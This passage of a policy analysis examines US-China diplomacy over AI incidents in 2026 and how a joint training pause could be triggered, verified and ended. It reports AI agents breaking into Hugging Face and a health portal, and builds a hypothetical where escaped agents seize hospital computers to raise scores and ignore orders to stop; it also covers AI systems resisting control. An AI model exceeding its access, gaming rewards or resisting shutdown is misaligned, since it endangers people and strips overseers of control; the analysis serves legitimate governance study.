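Chinese state media treated the incidents largely as American failures. Before the two governments discussed AI in September, China Central Television attacked Anthropic in a post and set two conditions for talks. The United States would have to distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition and show that any rules also bound its own companies. The broadcaster asked why Washington did not investigate those companies and make them accept outside audits before asking China to restrict its models.

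This reaction resembles the case in Tan's model in which a country blames only its rival's system. If Chinese officials think carelessness at OpenAI caused the Hugging Face breach, they have little reason to doubt their own companies' models. The Center for American Progress suspects that the Communist Party fears an uncontrollable American model more than a Chinese one. But fear of American AI is still a reason to want American companies to slow down, and Chinese officials might offer something in return.

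There were also signs of concern about AI in general. In a speech at the launch of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, Xi said countries should take AI's inherent and secondary risks seriously. The television post left open the possibility of joint testing, and possibly joint regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

The state-run press was more hostile to Amodei's proposal. Qi's article in the Global Times described Amodei's essay as an attempt to protect the American lead. Experts in the article warned that such thinking could split the global AI supply chain, and called for open and inclusive governance instead.

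Chinese companies have said little in public about the incidents, and none of the main ones is known to have paused its work in response. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 by October. According to ChinaTalk, a campaign by Alibaba that was disclosed in September used 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models to target software engineering and other long tasks. This is consistent with the premise that rivals will not follow a pause. But the American pauses were short, and several became public only when they were over or nearly over, so Chinese companies had little time to match them.

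### Other reasons for stopping

The companies may have had reasons besides safety to pause. OpenAI had legal reasons to act after its agents broke into other companies' systems. State attorneys general opened investigations, and some members of Congress demanded hearings. A second breach while OpenAI was still training in the same way would have been much harder to defend. OpenAI had also pledged in its safety policy to pause development if a model reached the highest level of risk before the company had adequate controls.

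Rivalry strengthens the motive to guard against theft. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to protect the parameters, and a Chinese competitor that stole them could erase the company's lead almost immediately. A six-week delay might therefore help Anthropic stay ahead, so the November pause is weaker evidence that a company will give up a competitive advantage for safety.

Critics also pointed to public image. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for slower progress in September. The shares began trading on November 19, and Amodei announced the training delay 11 days later. A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or could check when training starts. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept selling new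 products, including two models released on November 9.

The same post gives some reasons to think the delay was real. Anthropic had already mentioned it in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, and had also warned investors there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's announcement, which might suggest that investors did not consider a six-week delay very costly. But index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise is hard to interpret.

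Anthropic probably lost more through an earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had likely used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The company was then at or near the front, so the decision fits the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which a clear frontrunner is better able to pause alone. A company already behind might have released the model.

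Some people thought all these measures were far too small. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would require slowing progress for many years, far longer than the American lead allows. He wants the United States to pause research soon, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown.

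### Whether any government withdrew a widely used system

No government is known to have withdrawn a widely used AI system because of the break-ins that companies disclosed from July onwards. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 removed a system that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it was a precaution taken before any known harm. Rivalry was part of the reason, since officials worried that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use such models.

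GPT-5.6 Sol is the most interesting case because it took part in the attack on Hugging Face and customers were already using it. OpenAI deactivated the research prototype and restricted access to it, but neither the company nor the government is known to have withdrawn GPT-5.6 Sol. Fear of China could explain why nobody did, but so could the company's wish to keep its revenue or the belief that the fault lay in how OpenAI had set up the test.

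If the belief about the test was correct, withdrawing the model would have deprived customers of a useful service without preventing much harm. Even a government with no foreign rival might have left the model available. The decision would have been much harder if GPT-5.6 Sol had attacked Hugging Face while doing ordinary work for a customer, because OpenAI could not have removed that danger by changing its tests.

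## What the United States and China have agreed about AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, but neither promised to pause or withdraw any AI. In July, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, an American company. If they had broken into a Chinese bank's network instead, Chinese officials might have mistaken the break-in for a deliberate attack, and the US government had no channel meant for telling them it wasn't.

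### The first talks, 2023–24

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California. Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency channel for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. Officials from both sides met in Geneva the following May.

Four people who attended the Geneva meeting told the newspaper that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. The Chinese officials soon turned to export controls, which they saw as another American effort to hold China back. They may remember the meeting differently.

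Biden and Xi reached an understanding on AI and nuclear weapons in Peru in November 2024. The Los Angeles Times describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The White House's summary at the time was narrower, saying that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That would still allow AI to help with early warning, for example. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the understanding "a breaking of the seal". He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but said the team did not seem very interested.

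### Why the talks resumed

The Trump administration became interested in spring 2026, after Anthropic unveiled Mythos. People in industry and government saw the model as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into banks, health systems and government databases. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in Washington and Beijing had led to quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel. These discussions took place without a disaster, which is some evidence that rivals can respond to a frightening capability before it does serious harm.

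But Mythos also showed how powerful AI had become. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, said many Chinese technologists were impressed by the model "to the point of despair". Mythos could therefore have made both governments want a way to talk while also giving China a stronger reason to catch up.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Bessent said the two countries could talk because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). This fits Roussel and colleagues' result that a frontrunner is better able to show restraint, although Bessent was only explaining why his government was willing to talk.

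The governments gave much of the work to their trade negotiators. Fudan University thinks they did so because the trade teams already met often and had a fairly stable relationship. It also expected the arrangement to draw the AI talks towards trade and export controls, the subject that had derailed the Geneva meeting. Bessent prepared the dialogue with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. Before the September summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

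### The two texts of September 2026

The White House published its account of the summit on September 25, and China's State Council published its own the next day. The table compares their passages on AI, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides agree "on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
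| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to set one up for SI incidents | Agreed to set one up for AI incidents |
| Promise to stop or slow anything | None | None |

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only AI that surpasses humans. According to Yeni Şafak's *US and China reach $30B tariff consensus*, the White House said both countries had agreed to use the term for "applicable technologies". The Chinese passage still refers to AI. The difference is harmless as long as both governments mean the same thing, but it might matter if a government tried to keep a failure quiet by arguing that the faulty system was not an applicable technology.

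Neither passage requires a government to report an incident, so the agreement is closer to the 1963 hotline than to the notification convention that followed Chernobyl.

### What happened in November

Bessent gave a fuller description on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. The Treasury released the text, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Each government could use the channel to warn the other promptly of serious incidents.

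Testing before release may lead a company to delay a new model, but it does not affect agents already running in hospitals. Bessent did not propose a joint rule for switching off such systems.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and discussed AI. Trump told NBC that both wanted at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what the minimum would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese government promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

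Bessent described the most specific result the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

The leaders' conversation may count as the November exchange both governments had promised. Neither government is known to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or the opening of the channel.

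The military understanding goes further than the September texts because it asks both countries not to do something. It is also broader than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent did not say which actions are "major" or whether an officer who approves an AI's plan in a few seconds counts as involved. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that The Epoch Times asked the White House for more detail and received no answer before publication.

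The understanding may also require little sacrifice from either country. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", and it leaves both countries free to build more military AI. Seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones.

### What the incident channel would need

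Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and probably assign technical staff to the work. He added that whether the channel lasted would depend on how the governments protected sensitive information.

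The July break-in shows why domestic reporting has to come first. OpenAI took days to realise its own agents were responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, the American government could not have sent a prompt warning, because it would not have known there was anything to report.

Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to a website or other internet resource in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. The earlier American proposal was about threats to national security. The table gives rough ratings of known events and the hospital example against these three thresholds.

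| Event | Unauthorised access in either country | Serious physical or economic harm | Threat to national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Probably not | Arguable |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian government health portal | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Agents order wrong doses in their own country's hospitals | No | Yes | Arguable |
| Amazon finds a way around Fable 5's safeguards | No | No | Yes, judging by the June order |

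No single threshold covers all four events. The first threshold would exclude the hospital disaster because the agents there had permission to use the systems they misused. The second would exclude break-ins that reveal a serious danger but do little damage. The third leaves most to a government's own judgement, and each government might decide that its own accidents do not qualify.

The governments also have to decide who will respond to alerts. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out two days before the summit that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trade officials helped negotiate the channel, but they are unlikely to be able to assess an AI agent's activity logs at short notice. Triolo suggests that technical staff could work through existing AI safety institutions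 or new regulators. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks an alert about an incident that affects nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

A government that says an incident was an accident also has to be believed, which is difficult because an attacker would say the same. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how either government would assure the other that a break-in by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. In the article, which The Straits Times quotes in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he calls a hotline a possible step in the right direction.

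Suppose Chinese officials think an intrusion is as likely to be deliberate as accidental, and Washington tells them it was an accident. If they think Washington would send this message after 90% of accidents but also after 60% of deliberate attacks, the message reduces their estimate of the chance that the intrusion was deliberate only from 50% to 40%. Suppose instead that the message includes logs of the agents' activity, and that they think Washington would send convincing logs after 90% of accidents but could fake them after only 10% of deliberate attacks. Their estimate then falls to 10%.

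An early warning can also help persuade the victim that an incident was an accident, even without logs, because an attacker who warns the victim gives up surprise. If Washington would warn Beijing before the Chinese noticed anything in 30% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, a warning would lower Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack from 50% to about 14%. Fast reporting by companies could therefore partly replace the disclosure of sensitive evidence, such as logs that reveal how a company monitors its agents.

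Even a channel that worked perfectly would not oblige either government to act on a warning. In the hospital example, the government could tell its rival that the agents were ordering wrong doses but still keep them running. The rival could ignore the warning or switch off its own similar agents.

A warning about one country's accident might still make restraint more likely, but only if the rival concluded that its own systems might fail in the same way.

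### What each government says about restraint

American officials accept limited safeguards but reject anything that might make the country lose its lead. After Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Frudd reports that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". In September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported dialogue with China but said it must not drift towards global governance. Stan adds that Washington had asked the G20 not to govern AI.

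Bessent wants the United States to stay ahead because, he says, AI-based cyberattacks are carried out with Chinese models and American frontier laboratories provide the best defence. This argument would still apply in part if China agreed to a joint pause. Attackers would still have copies of the open-weight models that Chinese companies had already published, so he could still want better American models to defend against them.

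Chinese leaders speak more readily about control. At the White House in September, Xi called for human control of AI and described healthy competition as a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other, without winners and losers (Financial Express' *US-China talks*). In Shenzhen, he called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

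China did not propose a pause or a withdrawal in any of these statements. A government can believe that humans should control AI and still want to develop it as fast as possible. In May the Chinese foreign ministry said that the two countries should both promote AI's development and improve its governance. Xi's words may make it easier to ask China for restraint later, but they do not show that he would agree to it.

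### Suspicion on both sides

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Chinese officials had some reason to think so in 2026. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Chinese officials could easily have seen an American request for joint restraint that week as another attempt to slow China down.

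Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Chinese academics have also questioned American companies' motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for a joint pause three days after it filed confidentially to sell shares. It argues that a pause would make it harder for new competitors to enter the market and would extend Anthropic's advantage. Neither the commentary nor the paper is a statement of Chinese policy.

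Americans have two kinds of doubt about China, and they partly conflict. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes the suspicion among some people that China's claims to care mainly about practical uses of AI might conceal "an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". But the Los Angeles Times reports that most insiders think Beijing's instructions to its companies reflect its real aims. If they are right, China would lose less than the United States from a joint pause in AGI research.

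Remler doubts that China is behind by choice or knows little about the risks, and thinks shortages of computing power explain much of the gap. The newspaper adds that China could present itself as the weaker party to win concessions. American officials now believe this happened when China joined the World Trade Organization, and again in negotiations with the Obama administration over cybersecurity. They could therefore distrust a Chinese offer of restraint, as Beijing distrusts American ones.

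### Whether the agreement could grow

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve. He said the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. But he thinks a dialogue could build some confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

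Sisson is more hopeful. She expected no major breakthrough in November but told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

The Shenzhen meeting partly supports both views. The understanding on military decisions went beyond what the leaders had announced in September, which would be surprising if McGuire were right. But it is vague, and neither government is known to have agreed to any way of checking it. Expert judgements about what is politically possible have also gone out of date quickly. In May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. In September the two governments announced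 a dialogue, though only to exchange views.

Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump approved the talks partly because he was confident in the American lead. If Chan is right, the talks could become harder to continue once China closed the gap, even though two equal rivals would need an agreement more.

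## How a joint pause could be triggered, checked and ended

After a warning over their new incident channel, the United States and China would have to take several more steps to reach a joint pause. An example makes these steps easier to follow.

In a hypothetical disaster, an American company is testing new AI agents when some escape and spread through hospital networks in the United States and China. To raise their test scores, they take over the hospitals' computers, and 40 patients die before engineers contain the agents. The fault lies in a common training method that Chinese companies also use. It taught the agents to ignore an order to stop if obeying would lower their scores.

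For the two countries to pause this kind of training together, six things have to be true:

1. Both governments learn of the incident.
2. They agree on its cause.
3. Each believes that its own companies' systems share the flaw.
4. Each is willing to stop if the other stops.
5. Each can check that the other has stopped.
6. They can agree when to resume.

### From the first hour to a shared diagnosis

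In the first hours, the company has to recognise the agents as its own and tell the American government, which then has to warn Beijing. OpenAI took days to recognise its own agents in July 2026.

Agreeing on the cause would probably take longer. Chinese officials might suspect an attack, and they would have little reason to accept an American company's account. The company could share a test that reproduces the fault, such as a set of tasks during which the agents receive an order to stop. Chinese engineers could run it on captured copies of the agents and then on their own companies' models, without disclosing the results. If the Chinese models also failed, officials would know that those models had the same flaw. If only the American agents failed, China would have good reason to want American AI paused but little reason to pause its own.

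A government that finds the flaw at home may keep quiet about it, so its rival needs some way to see the test results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes a way to do this without either side seeing the other's secrets. The model would run in a sealed part of a chip that executes only code both sides have approved, and a digital fingerprint would show that it was the same model the company trains or sells. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a powerful state's attempts to break the seal. Until better chips exist, foreign inspectors could watch the tests in person, though this would put secrets at greater risk.

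### An early scheme for companies

Companies could follow a similar sequence without waiting for a disaster. Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023) that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones, and other developers do the same when they hear of it. The developer then contains and studies the model. Work resumes only when the models reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

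The scheme does not specify how bad a test result must be to trigger a pause, or how closely another model must resemble the one that failed to be included. The hospital incident would partly settle how close the resemblance must be, because the danger comes from an identifiable training method.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers sign a contract with one another, with penalties for breaking it.
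- One auditor tests every developer's models and tells all of them to pause when any model fails.
- The law requires tests and pauses, and a regulator decides when work may resume.

They think the single auditor is the most promising version for the near future, and they eventually want a law. Under a contract, a company could pay the penalty and carry on. Companies could also abuse any version. A company that is behind might trigger a pause to catch up, and a leader might trigger one to hold its competitors back.

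The contract could also break antitrust law, because a court may treat an agreement between competing companies to hold back their products as an illegal restriction of competition, whatever their motives. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits such agreements, and Section 1 of the American Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may not accept the public benefit as a defence.

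One proposal is for each company to promise independently to pause, and for an auditor to tell the companies about each other's failed tests so that they never have to speak directly. But a company that can't discuss a pause with its competitors will find it hard to make its own pause conditional on theirs. A government order would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than making a deal.

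Alaga and Schuett thought it unlikely that pauses in the United States would let China catch up, because they expected the pauses to be short, export controls to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, and those companies to have less incentive to build frontier models. The argument about incentives is much less convincing now that several Chinese companies compete close to the frontier. A pause of weeks would still be too short to make China likely to catch up.

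### Stopping for 30 days at a time

Ten days after the escape, both governments believe that their companies are using a dangerous method, but neither knows whether the other will stop. The United States could announce that its companies will stop using the method for 30 days, and for another 30 if Chinese companies have stopped too. If China ignored the offer, the United States would lose about one month of its lead, which has averaged seven months.

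The first 30 days of this offer are unconditional, and the rest depends on what China does. The unconditional period gives investigators time to work and shows China that the United States is serious.

The value of this arrangement depends on how quickly each side would discover cheating. Suppose the United States gains 5 from each month of a joint pause and loses 10 from each month it pauses while China secretly continues. If it commits to pausing for a full year, it gains 60 if China keeps its word and loses 120 if China cheats throughout. It should therefore agree only if it is at least 67% sure that China will comply. It needs less confidence if it can end its pause as soon as it discovers cheating.

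| Time needed to discover cheating | Loss if China cheats from the start | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 | 14% |
| 3 months | 30 | 33% |
| 6 months | 60 | 50% |
| 12 months or more | 120 | 67% |

Dividing the year into 30-day steps helps only if a country checks on its rival before renewing its pause. Otherwise, the country is no better off than if it had committed itself for the whole year.

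Quick discovery also gives China a reason to keep its word. Suppose secret training is worth 15 a month to China until the United States finds out and resumes, while an honest joint pause is worth 5 a month. A year of honest pausing is worth 60, so China would do better by cheating only if it went undiscovered for more than four months.

The first step also has to be easy to reverse. A company can restart on day 31 only if it has kept its researchers and computers ready. The offer has to specify exactly what stops. If it covers only "agents", a company could keep using the faulty method on a model it calls something else, and the two governments would argue about whether this was cheating.

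### Checking that training has stopped

Scher and Thiergart assume that a government might spend billions of dollars evading an agreement. They want checks that would make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, although weaker checks could still be useful in combination. The table gives their late-2024 estimates of how feasible the main methods are and how long each would take to prepare.

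| Method | What it can show | Feasibility and preparation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Secret projects and many other violations | High, under 1 year | People must dare to speak |
| Satellite images | Construction of data centres | High, under 1 year | Cannot tell AI from other uses |
| Counting chips on site | Whether declared chips are still there | High, under 1 year | Misses undeclared chips |
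| Cutting off the power | That the chips are doing nothing | High, under 1 year | Also stops useful services |
| Limits on connections between chips | That they cannot join a large training run | High, under 1 year | New training methods may get round it |
| Comparing power use with a known pattern | Whether chips still do work that inspectors approved | High, under 2 years | Inspectors must see the code at first |
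| Repeating parts of declared work | Whether chips did what their owner reported | Medium, 1 to 5 years | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Tamper-proof devices beside the chips | What the chips are doing | Medium, 2 to 5 years | Needs new hardware in large numbers |

The limits on connections between groups of chips would let each group keep serving users but stop it from usefully joining a large training run. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it. To answer users' questions, a group of perhaps 128 chips needs a fast internal network but exchanges only text with the outside world. Inspectors would check the networking equipment and install cameras, but wouldn't need to see the code. The limits might, however, interfere with services that handle images or video.

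Measuring a data centre's power use would be less reliable, because a government could disguise training as ordinary use by slowing the training by perhaps 20%. Checking the owner's records is also imperfect, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run reported as 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) might really take 1.5 × 10²⁵. If inspectors allow for that extra work, an owner whose chips didn't repeat anything could use the allowance for secret training.

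In the weeks after the hospital incident, the governments would have to rely on the simplest methods. They could switch off the largest training clusters, let foreign inspectors watch the electricity meters and backup generators, and interview staff. Few of these methods need new technology, but governments would have to let foreigners into some of their most sensitive buildings. Scher and Thiergart note that access can often replace technology in this way. Switching off a data centre that both trains models and serves customers would also cut off those customers, turning the pause into a withdrawal.

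### A draft agreement for a longer halt

If the flaw turned out to be hard to fix, the governments might want to pause for years. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement for such a pause in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while keeping today's applications available.

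The draft sets limits on the number of operations that a developer may use to train a model.

- Above 10²⁴, it bans training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about three times as much.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers must submit their code and data, use only approved techniques and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without permission.

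Companies could keep running existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. The draft allows exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

Anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a declared site. Each country would list these sites and their chips within 120 days and update the list at least every 90 days. The council in charge would initially consist of the United States and China, and each could veto its decisions.

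In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower the training limits at once. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This would suit the hospital incident, because the pause could begin the same day and both governments would have a month to study the evidence. But the power would exist only if the countries had already joined the agreement. If they began negotiating after the incident, the first lists of chips might not be due until 120 days after the agreement took effect, four times the length of the emergency pause.

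The draft also restricts research, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. A single discovery can also speed this up. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, produced a sevenfold reduction.

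Governments would find it hard to enforce a ban on research, but Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work, so interviews and whistleblowers might uncover much of it. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. They support a halt, so they may be too optimistic about how well the agreement would work.

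### Deciding when to resume

A 30-day pause ends by itself unless the governments renew it, but a longer one needs a rule for ending it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specified when its purpose would be achieved and the whole treaty could end. The treaties mostly explained how a single country could leave.

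Finke compared seven rules for an agreement like MIRI's and graded them on four qualities. He thinks accuracy matters most, meaning how well a rule tracks whether AI has become safe enough. Sovereignty, or how much freedom the rule leaves each country, is second, and the ease of verifying that a country has met the condition is third.

| Rule for ending or relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
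|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A country may leave after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Countries create a joint AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Countries choose the condition later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

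If a pause ended only after a period without incidents, someone who wanted to prolong it could cause an incident on purpose. A quiet period would also provide little evidence about more powerful models that nobody had trained yet.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions by the end of that period, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He chose four months because no one has built a frontier data centre in less time, so members could respond if a country outside the agreement began to build one.

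If the United States and China disagree about whether to continue the halt, Finke's plan lets the country that wants to resume refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to end, while MIRI's lets the country that wants to continue veto a higher limit. A government that worries most about its rival would probably prefer Finke's rule, and one that worries most about AI would probably prefer MIRI's.

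A fixed end date can weaken a pause before the date arrives. In the earlier example, honest pausing was worth 5 a month to China and secret training was worth 15. If two months remain and the United States would take one month to discover cheating, China gets 10 by keeping its word and 15 by cheating. Companies may also spend the last months preparing to restart. Alaga and Schuett warn that improvements companies make during a pause could produce a sudden jump in ability when it ends. Raising the limits gradually would reduce this danger but not remove it.

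After the hospital incident, the governments might need only a narrow rule that lets companies resume training once they have replaced the faulty method and their new agents reliably obey orders to stop. But a system can pass a test and still have flaws. In a case that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers in ten test cases, and none succeeded in all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. The governments should therefore let outsiders, including engineers from the rival country, try to make the new agents fail before training resumes.

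### If systems already in use must be withdrawn

So far, hospitals in both countries have kept using their own AI agents. Suppose investigators then find that companies trained those agents with the same faulty method. A pause in training would leave the agents running. Alaga and Schuett foresaw this problem, and their scheme also restricts access to similar models already in use, so it combines a pause with a withdrawal.

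A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for all users, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model for all users, because they have their own copies. MIRI's draft accepts this limit. By mid-2025 companies had trained between 50 and 100 models above its proposed ceiling and published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues think governments could prevent people from substantially retraining these models but not from using them.

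Still, a government can protect patients without recalling every copy. It can forbid hospitals to use the faulty agents and tell companies that host the model to stop offering them. Most hospitals would obey, since they have licences and reputations to lose, but a criminal using the same model to break into hospitals would not. Open-weight models are therefore much harder to withdraw when the danger could come from anyone with a copy than when it comes from law-abiding users.

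A rival would find a withdrawal harder to check than a pause in training. According to Scher and Thiergart, monitoring the use of a model requires knowing about every running copy and confirming that each follows the rules. They think the best approach is to keep the model's parameters inside a few closely guarded data centres, which is impossible once a developer has published them. A single server with eight H100 chips can run a fairly large open-weight model, and MIRI's draft leaves sites with up to 16 of these chips unmonitored.

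The methods that work best for training also help less here. Limits on connections between chips are designed to let data centres keep answering users, so they can't show whether some of those users are hospitals.

But hospitals have many more witnesses than secret laboratories. If China said its hospitals had stopped using the agents, thousands of doctors and nurses would know whether this was true. American inspectors could visit randomly chosen hospitals and interview staff, who would need protection if they reported a violation. Such inspections would work poorly for agents that a few people use in secret, such as those in military planning.

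Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, discusses how to respond to AI systems that people can no longer control, but doesn't cover verification or relations between states. If the loss of control is accidental, he recommends automatic cut-offs prepared in advance, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market crashes. If an AI system is actively resisting, he recommends that officials escalate their measures step by step, because the system may adapt to each one. In the worst cases, these measures include shutting down power and communications. An AI system that has spread across borders may force governments either to cooperate or to act on another country's territory without permission.

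Gruetzemacher also insists that officials remove the threat before they restart anything. Escaped agents might have left dormant copies on hospital computers that could become active again when the network came back. A fixed 30-day period is therefore riskier for a withdrawal than for a pause in training. After 30 days, the governments should review the evidence and restore only the agents engineers have repaired and the networks they have cleaned.

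He thinks leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know society can cope, and suggests strengthening food and medicine supplies and electricity networks first. This would reduce a country's absolute loss from withdrawing its AI, which an agreement with a rival can't do.

### Objections

Either country might continue in secret, and how much it could achieve depends on how many chips it could hide. The table uses Scher and colleagues' figures for how hard data centres are to find and how fast H100 chips can train a model. It assumes that large clusters are as efficient as small ones. The final column is for a training run 100 times MIRI's limit.

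| Hidden chips | Difficulty of finding them | Time to reach MIRI's limit | Time to reach 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Increasingly difficult below this size | 4 months | 32 years |

A country could therefore break MIRI's limit quickly with a cluster that others might not find. But to complete the larger run during a single 30-day pause, it would need a data centre big enough for intelligence agencies to notice. The possibility of secret work is a much more serious objection to a pause that lasts years, especially if research keeps making training more efficient.

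Governments might also exempt their armed forces. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to let foreign inspectors examine the code of its military AI, and a large enough exemption would let either country move forbidden training to a military site. MIRI's draft does not list military AI among its exceptions. A compromise might let armed forces keep using existing models but limit the connections between their chips, which inspectors can check without reading the code. Scher and Thiergart also advise countries to build AI data centres away from sensitive military bases, so that visits reveal less. But neither measure would work if an army refused to disclose where its chips were.

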